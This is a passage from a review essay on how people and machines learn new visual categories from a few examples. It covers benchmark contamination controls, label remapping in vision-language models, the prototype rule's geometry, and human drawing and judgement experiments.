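Before this extra training, one of the models correctly answered 62% of the original questions and 78% of the altered ones, which were somewhat easier. After training on the original questions three times, it correctly answered 99% of them but only 56% of the altered ones. Older methods gave less consistent results. Changing the order of the answer options and checking for a drop in accuracy missed some of the models that had been trained on the questions. Another method, comparing scores with the pictures removed, works only if the researchers have a copy of the model that was never trained on the test.

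Park and colleagues' method detects memorised questions but not familiarity with a class. A model may have learned about a kind of beetle from thousands of other photographs without seeing the test questions. It would then do well on both the original and the altered pictures, so its scores would not show that the beetle was familiar.

Using material made after training ended is more reliable. A digital embryo grown today can't be in an existing model's training data, and researchers have used newly described species for the same reason. The dates still need checking, because people may have put photographs of a species online years before anyone named it, and developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Published papers have also included pictures of other digital embryos since at least 2003, so a model may already have learned something useful about their rounded shapes.

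### Familiar things with new names

Researchers can also keep the pictures and change the labels. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) did this with 11 open vision-language models with between 0.5 billion and 11 billion weights. Each task had four classes. One task used simple shapes in random colours, sizes and positions, another used small photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes, and a third used pictures of clothing. In the standard condition, the examples in the prompt were labelled with their ordinary names. The remapped condition replaced every class name with an arbitrary one, so a cat might be a "blorp". A model that could already recognise cats would still need the examples to name them correctly.

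Only two of the 11 models clearly learned the new names. Qwen2-VL-7B named 50% of the shapes correctly with no examples and 98% with 16 examples, and its accuracy on the photographs rose from 32% to 80%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 48% to 100% on the shapes and from 24% to 61% on the photographs. Most of the others stayed near the chance level of 25%. Rostami also tested four commercial models, which have since been superseded. All four improved on the photographs, reaching 50% to 89% after eight examples.

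The results with ordinary names were very different. Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model, was 94% accurate on the photographs with no examples but 43% accurate after just one, when it began repeating the name of the most recent example on 83% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, fell from 88% to 12% after a handful of examples, even though it could learn arbitrary names for the same photographs. The remapped condition is useful because a score with familiar names can be high when a model has learned nothing from the examples, or low when it can learn from them.

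A third condition kept the ordinary names but shuffled them among the examples. Qwen2-VL-2B scored about the same with shuffled names as with correct ones, which means it made little use of which name went with which picture.

Rostami argues that only learning from the examples can raise accuracy above chance in the remapped condition, because the new names carry no information. But two of the models scored about 50% on the shapes with no examples. One possible reason is that the names stayed the same throughout the task. Suppose a model arbitrarily picks a different name for each of the four shapes and keeps using it. If the experimenter also assigned the names at random, there is a 7 in 24 (29%) chance that at least two of the four will match. The model would then score at least 50% without having learned anything, and asking more questions would not lower its score. Reassigning the names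 on every trial would solve this. Otherwise, the experimenter should measure how far accuracy rises above its level with no examples, rather than above chance (25%).

As with the chair called a "blomwich", new names don't make the classes new. Rostami describes the shapes task as free of contamination from training, but all eight models with reported results on it named the shapes perfectly when they could use the ordinary words. Remapping is therefore a good test of whether a model uses its examples, but not of whether it can learn to see a new distinction.

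### Questions with and without an expected answer

Prior knowledge can also hide what a learner can do. A vision-language model asked to count the legs of a three-legged peacock in an image will often answer "two". Either it can't count the legs or it is relying on what it knows about birds. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed five tasks to separate these explanations, covering counting, colour, shape, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another.

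Each task came in three settings. In the complex setting, the pictures showed recognisable things such as animals and traffic signs. Some looked normal, so general knowledge and the picture led to the same answer. In others, an image generator had changed the detail in question, so general knowledge led to the wrong answer. Two people independently checked each edited picture, and the researchers kept only the 510 of 936 for which both chose the intended answer and found no fault with the image. The simple setting used abstract shapes, which have no expected colour or position. The no-prior setting also used abstract shapes, but its questions used phrases such as "the target object" without identifying the target.

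In the complex setting, examples helped mainly with the edited pictures. With 16 examples in the prompt, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, improved by 27.2 percentage points on the edited pictures and 2.9 points on the normal ones. A smaller version with 32 billion weights gained 15.1 points on the edited pictures and lost 1.6 on the normal ones. If the examples had only taught the models how to format their answers, scores should have improved on both kinds of picture. It seems that the models could often already detect the right answer, and that the examples led them to use it.

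Wang and colleagues also checked that the content of the examples mattered, not just the length of the prompt. In a counting test, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 32.1% with no examples, 54.4% with 16 examples, and 28.4% when blank images replaced the pictures in the examples. Few-shot experiments could easily include the same control.

In another control, the researchers gave the model a short description such as "A girl carrying an umbrella" instead of the picture and asked which of six directions the object faced. Guessing would give 16.7%, but the model scored 42.1% on the normal pictures and 2.7% on the edited ones without seeing either. Every edited picture in this task showed an object facing up or down, so the model may have scored low on them because it avoided those two answers.

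The no-prior setting produced some of the largest improvements, but they are easy to misread. On the direction task, Gemma-4 31B rose from 15.8% with no examples to 92.0% with 16. In the simple setting, where the question was clearer, it rose from 79.2% to 100%. The model could already judge directions fairly well, but the no-prior question didn't make clear which object to judge. Wang and colleagues make the same point, and treat this setting as a measure of how well a model works out the task from examples.

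None of these tasks involves learning a new object class, but the same design would suit an experiment that did. Some test objects should belong to the new class but look like members of a familiar one. If a learner gets only those objects wrong, the familiar class is probably interfering, and a few more examples may be enough to correct the errors.

The table matches each sense in which something can be new to the controls that test it.

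| What should be new | Control for people | Control for machines | What the control can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual object | Ask whether they have seen it | Search the training data, or use pictures made after training | The learner may know other members of the class |
| The class | Ask what they would call it, and test them before the first example | Assign new names, and measure accuracy with no examples | The learner may already see the class and lack only its name |
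| The features | Have a separate group sort the test objects without examples | Have the network sort pictures without labels | The learner may have the right features but not know which ones define the class |
| The task | Ask about earlier experiments, and give everyone the same practice with other classes | Compare clear and unclear instructions, and try blank examples | Skills from similar tasks may still help |

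## How prior knowledge lets a learner generalise from a few examples

A class can pass every check for novelty and still be easy to learn, because the learner already has a good way of representing what it sees. In the simplest account of few-shot learning, all the prior knowledge is in how the learner represents images, which it learned from earlier experience and doesn't change while learning a new class. The examples only show it which representations belong to which class.

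### The prototype rule

A list of d numbers specifies a point in a space with d dimensions, as two numbers specify a point on a map. Suppose a learner represents each picture as such a point and sees K pictures of Lauz and K of Puns. It averages the K points for each class, number by number, to get a prototype of that class. It then gives a new picture the name of the class whose prototype is nearer. With one example per class, each prototype is that example's point.

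The brain could do this without changing its visual system. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) point out in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* that a single neuron can tell two classes apart. Each input's weight is the difference between the two prototypes on that input, and the neuron's threshold is halfway between the prototypes. The neuron then responds only to pictures that are nearer to one of the prototypes than to the other.

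The rule's accuracy depends on how far apart the classes are and how much their members vary. Suppose the centres of two classes are a distance Δ apart, and each of the d numbers varies around its class's centre in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let s = Δ/σ. For a test picture from the first class, let h be its squared distance from the wrong prototype minus its squared distance from the right one. The answer is correct when h is above zero.

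In units of σ², the average value of h is s². The errors in the two prototypes don't affect this average, because they are equally large and cancel out. They do make h vary, and its variance has three parts:

- 4s²(1 + 1/K), because the test picture and the wrong prototype vary along the line between the centres
- 8d/K, because the test picture's own peculiarities may happen to match the errors in either prototype, in any of the d dimensions
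- 4d/K², because one prototype may be further from its true centre than the other

The signal-to-noise ratio is the average of h divided by its standard deviation, which is s² / (2√(s²(1 + 1/K) + d(2/K + 1/K²))). When d is large, h roughly follows a bell curve because it is the sum of many small contributions, so accuracy is approximately Φ of this ratio, where Φ is the normal distribution function. A ratio of 0 gives 50% accuracy, and a ratio of 2 gives 98%.

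When s = 4 and d = 50, one example of each class gives a ratio of 16 / (2√(32 + 150)) = 0.59 and an accuracy of about 72%. Five examples of each class raise the ratio to 1.25 and accuracy to 89%. With unlimited examples the ratio is 2, so accuracy can't rise above 98%.

With a single example, the rule does better than guessing, even though that example is typically about √50 ≈ 7 standard deviations from the centre of its class and the two centres are only 4 standard deviations apart. This is because most of the example's distance from its centre is in directions along which the classes don't differ.

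A better representation can make up for a lack of examples. If the centres were 8 standard deviations apart instead of 4, one example would give 97% accuracy, about as good as unlimited examples in the original case. That improvement would come from what the learner had learned before it saw either class.

### Classes that differ in size and shape

Real classes don't all vary by the same amount in every direction. Sorscher and colleagues therefore treat each class as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that is longest in the directions in which its members vary most. Keeping only the largest terms, and calling the two classes 1 and 2, their formula for test pictures from class 1 is:

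SNR = ½ × [S + (R₂²/R₁² − 1)/K] / √[1/(D₁K) + O₂/K + O₁]

The predicted accuracy is again Φ of this ratio. R₁² and R₂² are the mean squared radii of the two ellipsoids, and S is the squared distance between their centres divided by R₁². O₁ and O₂ measure how much each class varies along the line between the centres. D₁ is the effective number of dimensions in which class 1 varies. If its radii are r₁, r₂ and so on, D₁ = (r₁² + r₂² + …)² / (r₁⁴ + r₂⁴ + …). For example, D₁ is 50 if the class varies equally in 50 directions, and about 1.5 if its squared radii are 9, 1 and 1.

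The formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for working out cases like the one above. *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, a student project by Kishida, simulated simple ball-shaped classes and found that with many examples the rule made fewer errors than the formula predicted. Kishida traced the difference to a missing factor of 1/D in an overlap term.

One prediction is that a learner can be good at recognising one class and bad at recognising the other. If class 1 varies more than class 2, a single example of class 1 is likely to be far from its centre, and many members of class 1 will be nearer to the class 2 prototype than to their own. In an extreme case found by Sorscher and colleagues, a network given one example each of two flowers correctly identified 87% of the pictures of prairie gentians but only 44% of those of plumbago, which is worse than guessing.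 This bias shrinks as the number of examples grows.

The theory also predicts that few-shot learning is easier when a class varies in many dimensions. Sorscher and colleagues keep the total variation constant as the number of dimensions grows, whereas in the worked example a larger d adds noise because each extra dimension adds variation. If the variation in the example were spread over 200 dimensions instead of 50, with the centres the same distance apart, accuracy after one example would rise from 72% to 88%.

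The number of dimensions also matters to an old argument in psychology about whether people remember a class as an average or as a collection of individual examples. With one example per class, the two accounts make the same predictions, because the average is the example. For larger numbers of examples, Sorscher and colleagues compared the prototype rule with one that stores every example and copies the label of the nearest. Storing examples worked better when there were many examples and few dimensions. The number of examples needed to beat the prototype rule grew exponentially with the number of dimensions, from about 7 per class in 20 dimensions to about 55 in 40. Earlier laboratory studies that favoured stored examples mostly used artificial classes with few dimensions, so they may be weak evidence about how people learn a new kind of animal from three photographs.

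### Tests on networks and brains

Sorscher and colleagues tested the rule on ResNet50, a network that had learned 1,000 classes of photographs. They chose 1,000 other classes, such as coatis and numbats, and used the rule to tell them apart two at a time. It was 92.0% accurate after one example of each class and 98.6% after five. With five examples, it averaged 56% on an untrained network and 66% on raw pixels. Nearly all of the network's success therefore came from its earlier training.

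The new classes shared features such as fur and snouts with classes the network had already trained on. Networks that had trained on more classes learned new ones better.

The researchers also tested the rule without any example pictures. They took numerical representations of the new classes' names from a model trained on text, and converted them into visual prototypes using a mapping they had worked out from the 1,000 familiar classes. This gave 93.4% accuracy, slightly better than with one picture. Coatis were new to the visual network, but the text model had already learned something about the word "coati", so it could not have helped in the same way with a made-up word such as "dax".

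The earlier training doesn't have to include class names. Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks*, trained a small network without labels to give similar representations to altered copies of the same photograph and different representations to different photographs. With ten examples per class, the prototype rule distinguished pairs of new classes with 86% to 89% accuracy, depending on the layer, compared with about 90% for a network trained with labels. A baby could, in principle, acquire good representations in a similar way before learning any words.

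Training with captions may still help a network learn new classes from a few pictures. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) compared modern networks on few-shot problems using class averages and no text. SigLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions, did better than DINOv2, which had learned from pictures alone. But the two networks also differ in other ways, so captions may not be the reason.

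Sorscher and colleagues also applied the rule to recordings from 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, made while macaques looked at pictures of 64 computer-generated objects. With five examples, the rule was 84% accurate on pairs of objects. It was 69% accurate using activity from V4, an earlier area, and barely better than guessing using a simulation of V1, which is earlier still. On the same pictures, ResNet50 scored 93% and AlexNet, an older network, scored 80%.

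In this test, the researchers did the learning, using activity that the monkeys' brains had already produced, so the monkeys themselves learned no new classes. Each "class" was also a single rigid object shown at different sizes, positions and angles, which makes the result stronger evidence about generalising across views than across different members of a class. The result does show that the brain activity contains information a simple learner could use. Such a learner wouldn't need much of the brain, since about 200 neurons did nearly as well as all the neurons available.

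St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, tested the formula on brain scans of eight people who had each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of natural scenes. They applied the prototype rule to broad classes such as food and sport. The geometry of the brain activity very accurately predicted the errors the rule made after five examples.

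Brains and networks seem to arrive at good representations in different ways. In the human visual cortex, the rule was more accurate in some areas mainly because the centres of the classes were further apart there. In the early and middle layers of networks, accuracy rose mainly because classes varied in more dimensions. Two learners could therefore be equally accurate for different reasons, so matching scores would not show that a network sees the way people do. St-Yves and colleagues based much of their comparison on brain activity predicted by a network they had trained on the scans, because the scans were noisy.

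The people in the scanner already knew what food was, so this study doesn't test how they learn either. Sorscher and colleagues suggest testing people on pairs of unfamiliar classes to see whether the pairs that are hard to tell apart using the networks and the macaque recordings are also hard for people, and whether people's errors are similarly lopsided. Lee and DiCarlo's learning models, which also use fixed representations, can be compared more directly with people.

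### Using known classes to describe new ones

A learner can also describe a new thing by comparing it with things it knows. For example, a platypus looks a bit like a duck, a beaver and a sea otter. Rule and Riesenhuber (2021), who give this example in *Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples*, tested the idea with a network trained on 2,000 classes. For any picture, the network's last layer outputs 2,000 numbers, each measuring how strongly the picture resembles one known class. They trained simple classifiers on these numbers to recognise 100 new classes, and compared them with classifiers that used earlier layers.

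With 2 to 32 examples of the new class, and equally many pictures of other things, the numbers for known classes worked best. Their advantage had almost disappeared at 64 examples. The last layer calculates these numbers from those in earlier layers, so they can't contain any information about the picture that the earlier layers lack. Their advantage must be that they put the useful information in a form a learner can pick up from a few examples. Once there are plenty of examples, the learner can find the useful combinations of the earlier numbers without that help.

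Many of the new classes closely resembled old ones. "Car wheel" was new, for instance, but the network had already learned to recognise bicycle wheels, steering wheels and Ferris wheels. Rule and Riesenhuber allowed this because they wanted to study how such similarities help, so their results may not apply to an object that resembles nothing the learner knows.

Rule and Riesenhuber's classifiers did poorly with one example of the new class and one of something else. Sorscher and colleagues got 92% from one example of each class, but their network only had to choose between those two classes. Rule and Riesenhuber's classifier had to tell car wheels from 99 other classes after seeing a picture from just one of those. They suggest that a better choice of contrasting example would help, as with the chromium tray and the blue one.

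In everyday life, people also have to distinguish a new class from all the classes they already know. Hosoda, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *A single fast Hebbian-like process enabling one-shot class addition*, added new classes to trained networks without changing the existing weights. They showed a network one picture of the new class, rescaled the resulting activity, and used it as the weights for that class. This resembles Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons are active together.

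Accuracy on the new classes was about 80% of what the networks achieved on their original classes. An earlier version of the method could seriously interfere with the original classes, but Hosoda and colleagues greatly reduced this problem by giving the new weights the same range and distribution as the old ones. No one knows whether the brain does anything similar, but one-shot learning doesn't seem to need a complicated mechanism if the representation is good enough.

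### Working out how an object came about

According to a rival account, people learn from one example by working out how the object could have come about. Someone who sees a single dax may conclude that a person attached two prongs to a handle and that one prong later got bent. The learner then doesn't treat the bend as part of what makes the object a dax. Bayesian Program Learning, a model that treats handwritten characters as series of pen strokes, is the best-known example of this approach.

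Peters and colleagues describe the difference between discriminative and generative models in terms of probability. A discriminative model learns to map an image directly to what is in it. A generative model also represents how likely various things are and what images they would produce. To recognise something, it has to work backwards from the image to the most probable cause. Both use prior knowledge, but a generative model includes knowledge about causes that a direct mapping can do without.

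If people use a fixed representation and the prototype rule, their mistakes should be predictable from the distances between representations, including which of two classes they will get wrong more often. But a theory about how objects come about doesn't predict any particular pattern of mistakes until someone specifies the process in detail.

A generative learner should be able to produce new members of a class. Experimenters can test this by asking people to draw them. A prototype is only a point, and the rule doesn't specify how to turn that point into an object. Knowledge of an object's history should also matter. Suppose two groups see the same picture of a notched object, and the experimenter tells one group that the notch is damage. If that group is more willing than the other to accept objects without notches as members of the class, people can't be relying only on a representation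 of the picture.

The students in Xu and Tenenbaum's study accepted far fewer other breeds of dog as "feps" after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one. This is some evidence against the plain prototype rule, because the average of three Dalmatians is still close to a typical Dalmatian, so the prototype would hardly have moved. A learner that considers how the examples were chosen has a reason to narrow the word's meaning. If one dog in ten were a Dalmatian, three randomly chosen feps would all be Dalmatians only one time in 1,000 if "fep" meant any dog, but every time if it meant Dalmatian.

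Fixed representations could also explain the students' choices, provided the learner kept track of how much the examples differ as well as their average. Sorscher and colleagues similarly suggest that people may use classes they already know to form expectations about how much a new class varies. The students' choices are therefore a bigger problem for the simplest version of the account than for fixed representations in general.

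It is also hard to tell the accounts apart by looking at how a system works. Peters and colleagues note that a network that processes an image in a single pass can, in principle, closely approximate the answers of a generative model. A fast response therefore doesn't rule out knowledge of causes. They suspect the brain combines both approaches.

Some models fall in between. *Few-Shot Learning of Visual Compositional Concepts through Probabilistic Schema Induction* (Lee, Webb and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that builds prototypes from objects and the relations between them, such as one thing being inside another. It learned from a handful of examples in a more human-like way than a model that averaged ordinary network representations, partly because it gave more weight to relations that distinguished the classes. If a class consists of anything small inside anything large, its members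 may have nothing else in common, so averaging their representations may not help much. The result supports the idea that people use structured representations, but it doesn't settle whether they think about causes, because a list of relations doesn't describe how an object came about.

### Do more human-like representations help?

If people can learn from a few examples because they have good representations, making a network's representations more like theirs might help it learn from fewer examples. Researchers usually measure this similarity by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out, then checking whether the distances between the network's representations of the pictures give the same answer. Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths argued in 2023 that alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026)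 also cites studies in which alignment improved representations for a wide range of later tasks, though it doesn't mention few-shot learning specifically.

In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on thousands of small learning problems, each based on a concept such as "small animals" or "fabric items". Training changed the picture representations only by learning a single weighted recombination of their numbers. The training used no human judgements, but the new representations predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the originals did for all four networks tested.

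In one task, people sorted pictures into two categories with feedback, without being told the rule, such as whether the object belonged in a kitchen. Demircan and colleagues gave a simple learner the same pictures and feedback. It matched people's choices better when it used representations trained through practice at learning concepts from a few examples. Training on the same concepts without having to work out each one from examples was usually less effective. Such practice therefore seems to make representations more human-like. This does not show that human-like representations make learning faster, and people already knew concepts such as "kitchen" before the task.

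Networks that agree more closely with people about what looks similar may not be better at learning new classes. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to sort photographs into as few as eight very broad groups. These networks matched human similarity judgements better than networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes, and better than much larger models such as CLIP and DINOv3. However, Sorscher and colleagues found that networks learned new classes better when they had been trained on more classes. Training a network to separate only eight broad groups does little to make it represent the differences between a coati and a numbat. Mehta and Bonner accept that people must learn finer distinctions as well. Testing the eight-class and 1,000-class networks on the same new classes, with one example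 of each, would show whether agreeing with people about similarity helps a network learn new classes.

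## Judging and drawing new members of a class after one example

Someone who has seen one dax can show what they learned by saying whether another object is a dax, by sorting objects into daxes and other kinds of thing, or by drawing a new dax. The choice of task matters because people with different ideas of what a dax is can sort objects the same way. Suppose one person thinks any forked tool is a dax, while another thinks a dax must be wooden and have two prongs. Both will put a second wooden, two-pronged dax in the right pile if the alternatives are spoons and hammers.

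A yes-or-no question about each object can reveal the disagreement, but the answers also depend on how readily a person says yes. In the small 2017 version of their study, Morgenstern and colleagues tested people on shapes from the same class as the examples and from five related classes. People accepted shapes from outside the class, and the model that most resembled people's responses had a built-in bias towards "yes". Sorting avoids this bias by making people choose one class, but they must choose even if they think the object belongs to none. Drawing lets people show the variation they have in mind without choosing from the experimenter's options, but they may not draw everything they would accept, and some can't draw well.

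### Where people draw the boundary

In the main study by Morgenstern and colleagues, 500 people made yes-or-no judgements about 20 classes of outline shapes. Each person judged one display from each class, with one or 16 examples shown around the test shape, so nobody had to remember them.

The result of this task is a curve showing how often people said yes at each distance from the examples. There is no percentage correct, because the design didn't set a distance at which a shape stopped belonging to the class. According to *The Influence of Shape on Human Categorization*, Tiedemann's doctoral dissertation from the same research group, the study supported two predictions of a Bayesian theory of learning, that more examples should make the boundary of a class sharper and that more varied examples should make people accept a wider range of shapes.

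A small calculation shows where these predictions come from. Suppose shapes lie at whole-number steps from a base shape, and a class includes every shape up to some limit between 1 and 10 steps. The learner considers the ten limits equally likely and assumes that the examples are random members of the class. An example at step 3 rules out limits of 1 and 2. It also makes the smaller remaining limits more likely than the larger ones, because a random member of a class with limit L has a 1/L chance of being at step 3. The learner should then give a shape at step 4 a 77% chance of belonging, a shape at step 6 a 45% chance and a shape at step 10 a 7% chance.

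If the learner sees 16 examples and the furthest is at step 3, the chance that a shape at step 4 belongs to the class drops to about 1%, because 16 random members of a larger class would almost certainly have included something further out. If the furthest is at step 6, every shape up to step 6 must belong, while a shape at step 7 has only a 9% chance.

The curves combine many people's answers, which could also explain why the answers change gradually with distance. If everyone had a sharp boundary but put it in a different place, the combined curve would still slope gently. The study therefore doesn't show whether individuals are unsure after one example or confident but in disagreement with each other. Testing one person at many distances would show which is true, but that person would also see many more shapes from the class.

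The researchers compared people's answers with those of AlexNet, the older image network mentioned earlier, and ShapeComp, a model that Morgenstern, Hartmann and colleagues built from more than 100 measurements of a shape, such as its area and compactness. With 16 examples, both models were consistent with people's answers without any adjustment, but with one example they were consistent only if the researchers weighted the features differently for each class. For instance, a long limb might matter most for one class and overall roundness for another.

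Morgenstern and colleagues concluded that people use a fixed set of features when they have enough examples, but look for what is unusual about the object when they have only one. The failure of the fixed weights is better evidence for this than the success of the adjusted ones, because a model with separate weights for every class can more easily fit any set of answers. The result counts against the simplest version of the prototype rule, which measures distance in the same way for every class. However, the failure may also reflect AlexNet's representations, which are poor by current standards, and a newer network might predict the same one-example judgements without adjusted weights.

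### Drawing new members

In the 1990s the psychologist Jacob Feldman asked people to draw new members of a class after seeing one. Tiedemann describes an experiment in which the example was a dot on a line. Most people drew another dot on a line, and few drew a dot beside one. A dot placed at random would almost never land exactly on the line, so people had reason to think its position was part of what defined the object. But a dot and a line can vary in only a few ways.

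Tiedemann and colleagues used more complicated shapes. Seventeen people each drew 12 variations of each of eight shapes on a tablet, making 1,632 drawings. The researchers asked them to draw new objects of the same class, not copies.

To check whether the variations were more than bad copies, the researchers had 15 other people copy each shape three times, as accurately as they could. Another 15 people then saw an original shape with one copy and one variation, and had to pick the copy. They were right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

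The variations were also recognisable. As mentioned earlier, people identified which of the eight shapes had inspired each drawing with 86% accuracy. When the researchers divided the drawings into four groups by visual similarity to the original, accuracy was 87% to 89% in the three more similar groups and 79% in the least similar one. Even drawings that differed a lot from the original usually kept something that identified their class.

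Neither test would mean much alone. Someone could make drawings that are easy to sort by copying the example perfectly, which would show no generalisation, or avoid copying by drawing random scribbles that no one could sort. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) applies the same two standards to machines, under the names "recognizability" and "diversity".

People preserved whether a shape was angular or curved. Across the eight shapes, the proportion of straight lines in the original had a correlation of 0.99 with the average proportion in its variations. The tablet made this easy because people could switch between drawing freehand and in straight lines. People also kept many of the original shape's parts. When 15 other people marked matching parts, they found a counterpart for 71% of the original's area in variations of the same class, compared with 18% in variations of other classes.

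Some parts mattered more than others. Ten people marked the most distinctive parts of the shapes and drawings. They largely agreed, often choosing a spike, a twirl or an indentation. The researchers then replaced the most distinctive part of some drawings with that of a shape from another class. For comparison, they made other versions by swapping unremarkable stretches of outline of the same length.

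Fifteen new people sorted the altered drawings into the eight classes. They chose the drawing's original class 69% of the time when an unremarkable stretch had changed, but only 32% of the time when the distinctive part had changed. The amount of outline changed was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference. Most of the distinctive parts also made people more likely to choose the class the part came from.

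However, the borrowed parts came from the eight shapes people were choosing among. Someone who saw a twirl on an otherwise angular drawing could simply match it to the one shape with a twirl. The experiment therefore shows that a small distinctive part can outweigh the rest of an object when people sort it, but not that people had worked out why the part was there.

### Do the drawings require a generative model?

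Tiedemann and colleagues think that people use the single example to infer a generative model of the kind described earlier, then use that model to imagine new members. The drawings fit this account, but they also fit simpler ones.

People could sort the drawings accurately without knowing how the shapes came about, because they could compare each drawing with the eight originals. Consistent with this, they tended to sort a drawing correctly more often if it shared more of its area with the original (a correlation of 0.53). But they always sorted some drawings correctly that shared only about 30% of the original's area, perhaps because those drawings kept a general quality such as spikiness.

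A person could draw a new object by stretching and bending a copy of the example until it looked different enough, so drawing doesn't necessarily require more than comparison. *PACKER* describes a model that produces new members by making them similar to the remembered members of their own class and dissimilar to members of other classes. The model stores examples but no information about what caused them. A theory based on similarity can therefore include a "generative model" in the weak sense of something that can produce new members. The stronger claim, that people reason about how an object came to have its shape, needs other evidence.

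Each person drew variations of all eight shapes, so the contrast with other classes could have affected the drawings too. A reviewer pointed out that someone drawing variations of a second shape might try to avoid anything that looked like the first, which would make the drawings easier to sort than if each person had seen only one shape. In reply, Tiedemann and colleagues reported almost no correlation (−0.04) between how late in the experiment a person made a drawing and how often others sorted it correctly. They accepted that this didn't fully rule out the problem and suggested giving each person a single shape in future.

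The reviewer also questioned the idea that people break the example into parts, change them and put them back together. There is some evidence for this, because some variations had their parts in a different order, which simple stretching can't produce. When people found at least three matching parts in an original and a variation, the order was the same 77% of the time, reversed 7% and changed in some other way 17%. But only 30% of the comparisons had enough matching parts for this analysis, so clear reshuffling occurred in about 5% of all comparisons. The researchers moved their account of how people made the drawings into a section labelled as speculation.

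Later work on neural networks also weakened the argument that producing varied members of a class from one example is a peculiarly human skill. In *Diversity vs. Recognizability*, Boutin, Singhal and colleagues (2022) tested networks that generate new versions of a handwritten character from one example. Some came close to people in both the diversity and the recognizability of the characters they produced. Handwritten characters are a narrower domain than objects, but the result shows that a system's ability to produce good variations reveals little by itself about how the system represents a class.

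Another difficulty is that the researchers themselves added the spikes and twirls to the eight shapes, and natural objects may have fewer features that stand out so clearly. Tiedemann and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that participants must at least have shared the experimenters' assumptions about which features matter. That is a finding about people, but it doesn't show whether those assumptions come from knowledge of how things grow and are made or from a general habit of noticing whatever looks odd.

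The notched-object experiment suggested earlier would be a better test of causal reasoning. *Human shape perception spontaneously discovers the biological origin of novel, but natural* reports a related experiment in which people marked the axis of symmetry of shapes that looked either complete or bitten. They put the axis in similar places in both cases, as if they had allowed for the missing piece. The participants didn't judge which other shapes belonged to the same class, so someone would still need to combine the experiment with a one-shot task.

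### Building members from known parts

Using the same objects for judging and for making new members shows more clearly what each task adds. Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2023), in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, did this with "alien figures" built from one to three simple shapes. Before each problem, people saw the four shapes that could appear as parts. They then studied one to six figures with the same name and, with these still on the screen, judged which of 9 to 13 others should also have that name. In a second experiment, people made new figures with a digital tool, so the results didn't depend on drawing skill.

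People mostly assumed that rotating a figure or attaching its parts differently wouldn't change its class. A Bayesian model that learned short programs accounted well for their judgements. A program might select two parts, join them in any way, and rotate the resulting figure to any angle. The model favoured programs that had a high prior probability and made the examples likely. For instance, if the examples all had the same two parts joined in the same way, the model would assign a higher probability to the join mattering.

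When people made their own figures and the examples seemed to be part of an unfinished set, they strongly preferred to complete it. For example, someone who had seen a figure in three of four possible orientations might choose the fourth. A yes-or-no test could easily miss this preference, because the same person might have accepted all four orientations. The model couldn't fully explain these choices, so Zhou and colleagues needed a second model, which combined programs with neural networks, to capture them.

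People had a lot of help in this task. They knew all the possible parts in advance and could highlight identical ones by moving the mouse over them, so they only had to work out which arrangements the name covered. Someone who sees a single digital embryo has to decide what its parts are before considering how those parts are arranged.

### Learning more classes than there are examples

People can also use known parts and features to learn about a class without seeing any of its members. *'Less Than One'-Shot Learning* (2020) gives the example of a unicorn, which a person can learn about from the features it shares with horses and rhinoceroses. The paper, a theoretical study of machine learning, uses the term "less than one"-shot learning for cases where a learner acquires more classes than it has examples. Each example has a soft label, which gives its degree of membership in several classes.

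In *Can Humans Do Less-Than-One-Shot Learning?*, Malaviya, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022) tested 70 people with stick-figure dinosaurs. Each person saw two dinosaurs and invented DNA results, which gave percentages for how closely each dinosaur was related to three species the person never saw. They then viewed 20 figures one at a time and said which species each was closest to. These figures differed only in their position along a gradual series. Each person then repeated the task with a new series of figures and the same percentages.

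In one condition, the first dinosaur was 25% Species 2 and 75% Species 3, and the second was 75% Species 1 and 25% Species 2. A person might reason that Species 3 looks like the first dinosaur, Species 1 looks like the second, and Species 2 falls in between because it is equally related to both. They would then answer "Species 2" for a figure in the middle. Someone who averaged the two labels according to the figure's position between the dinosaurs would never give that answer, because Species 2 would always be at 25% and either Species 1 or Species 3 would be at least 37.5%.

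A model that inferred a prototype for each unseen species matched people's answers better than models that copied or averaged the labels. Its average error was 1.40, compared with 2.58 and 2.64. The comparison slightly favored this model, because the researchers had moved the prototypes towards people's answers. Still, it suggests that many people inferred what the unseen species looked like.

The species didn't exist, so the researchers couldn't score answers as right or wrong and measured consistency instead. A person's answers for the two series agreed 74% of the time, and the answers of two people with the same percentages agreed 68% of the time. Random choices among three species would agree 33% of the time. That baseline is a little low, because two people who ignored the same species and chose randomly between the other two would agree 50% of the time. The results show that people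 used the percentages systematically, but not that they learned the three classes correctly.

*Using Compositionality to Learn Many Categories from Few Examples* (Sucholutsky, Zhao and Griffiths, 2024) increased the number of classes to 22. People saw four aliens and a table giving the strength of each alien's eight features, which were labelled only A to H. They had to work out which feature each letter stood for, such as height or number of arms. Written descriptions then defined 18 more kinds of alien, some by comparison with the first four. Finally, people matched 22 pictures to 22 labels.

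People with the feature table got about 70% right, compared with 40% for a control group that had the same four pictures and the descriptions but no table. For aliens described by comparison with an example, the scores were about 60% and 10%. So people could use the table to work out the features and then apply them to aliens they hadn't seen. But each kind of alien had only one picture, so people matched pictures to descriptions and never had to recognise a second, different-looking member of a class.

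### What "256 concepts" means

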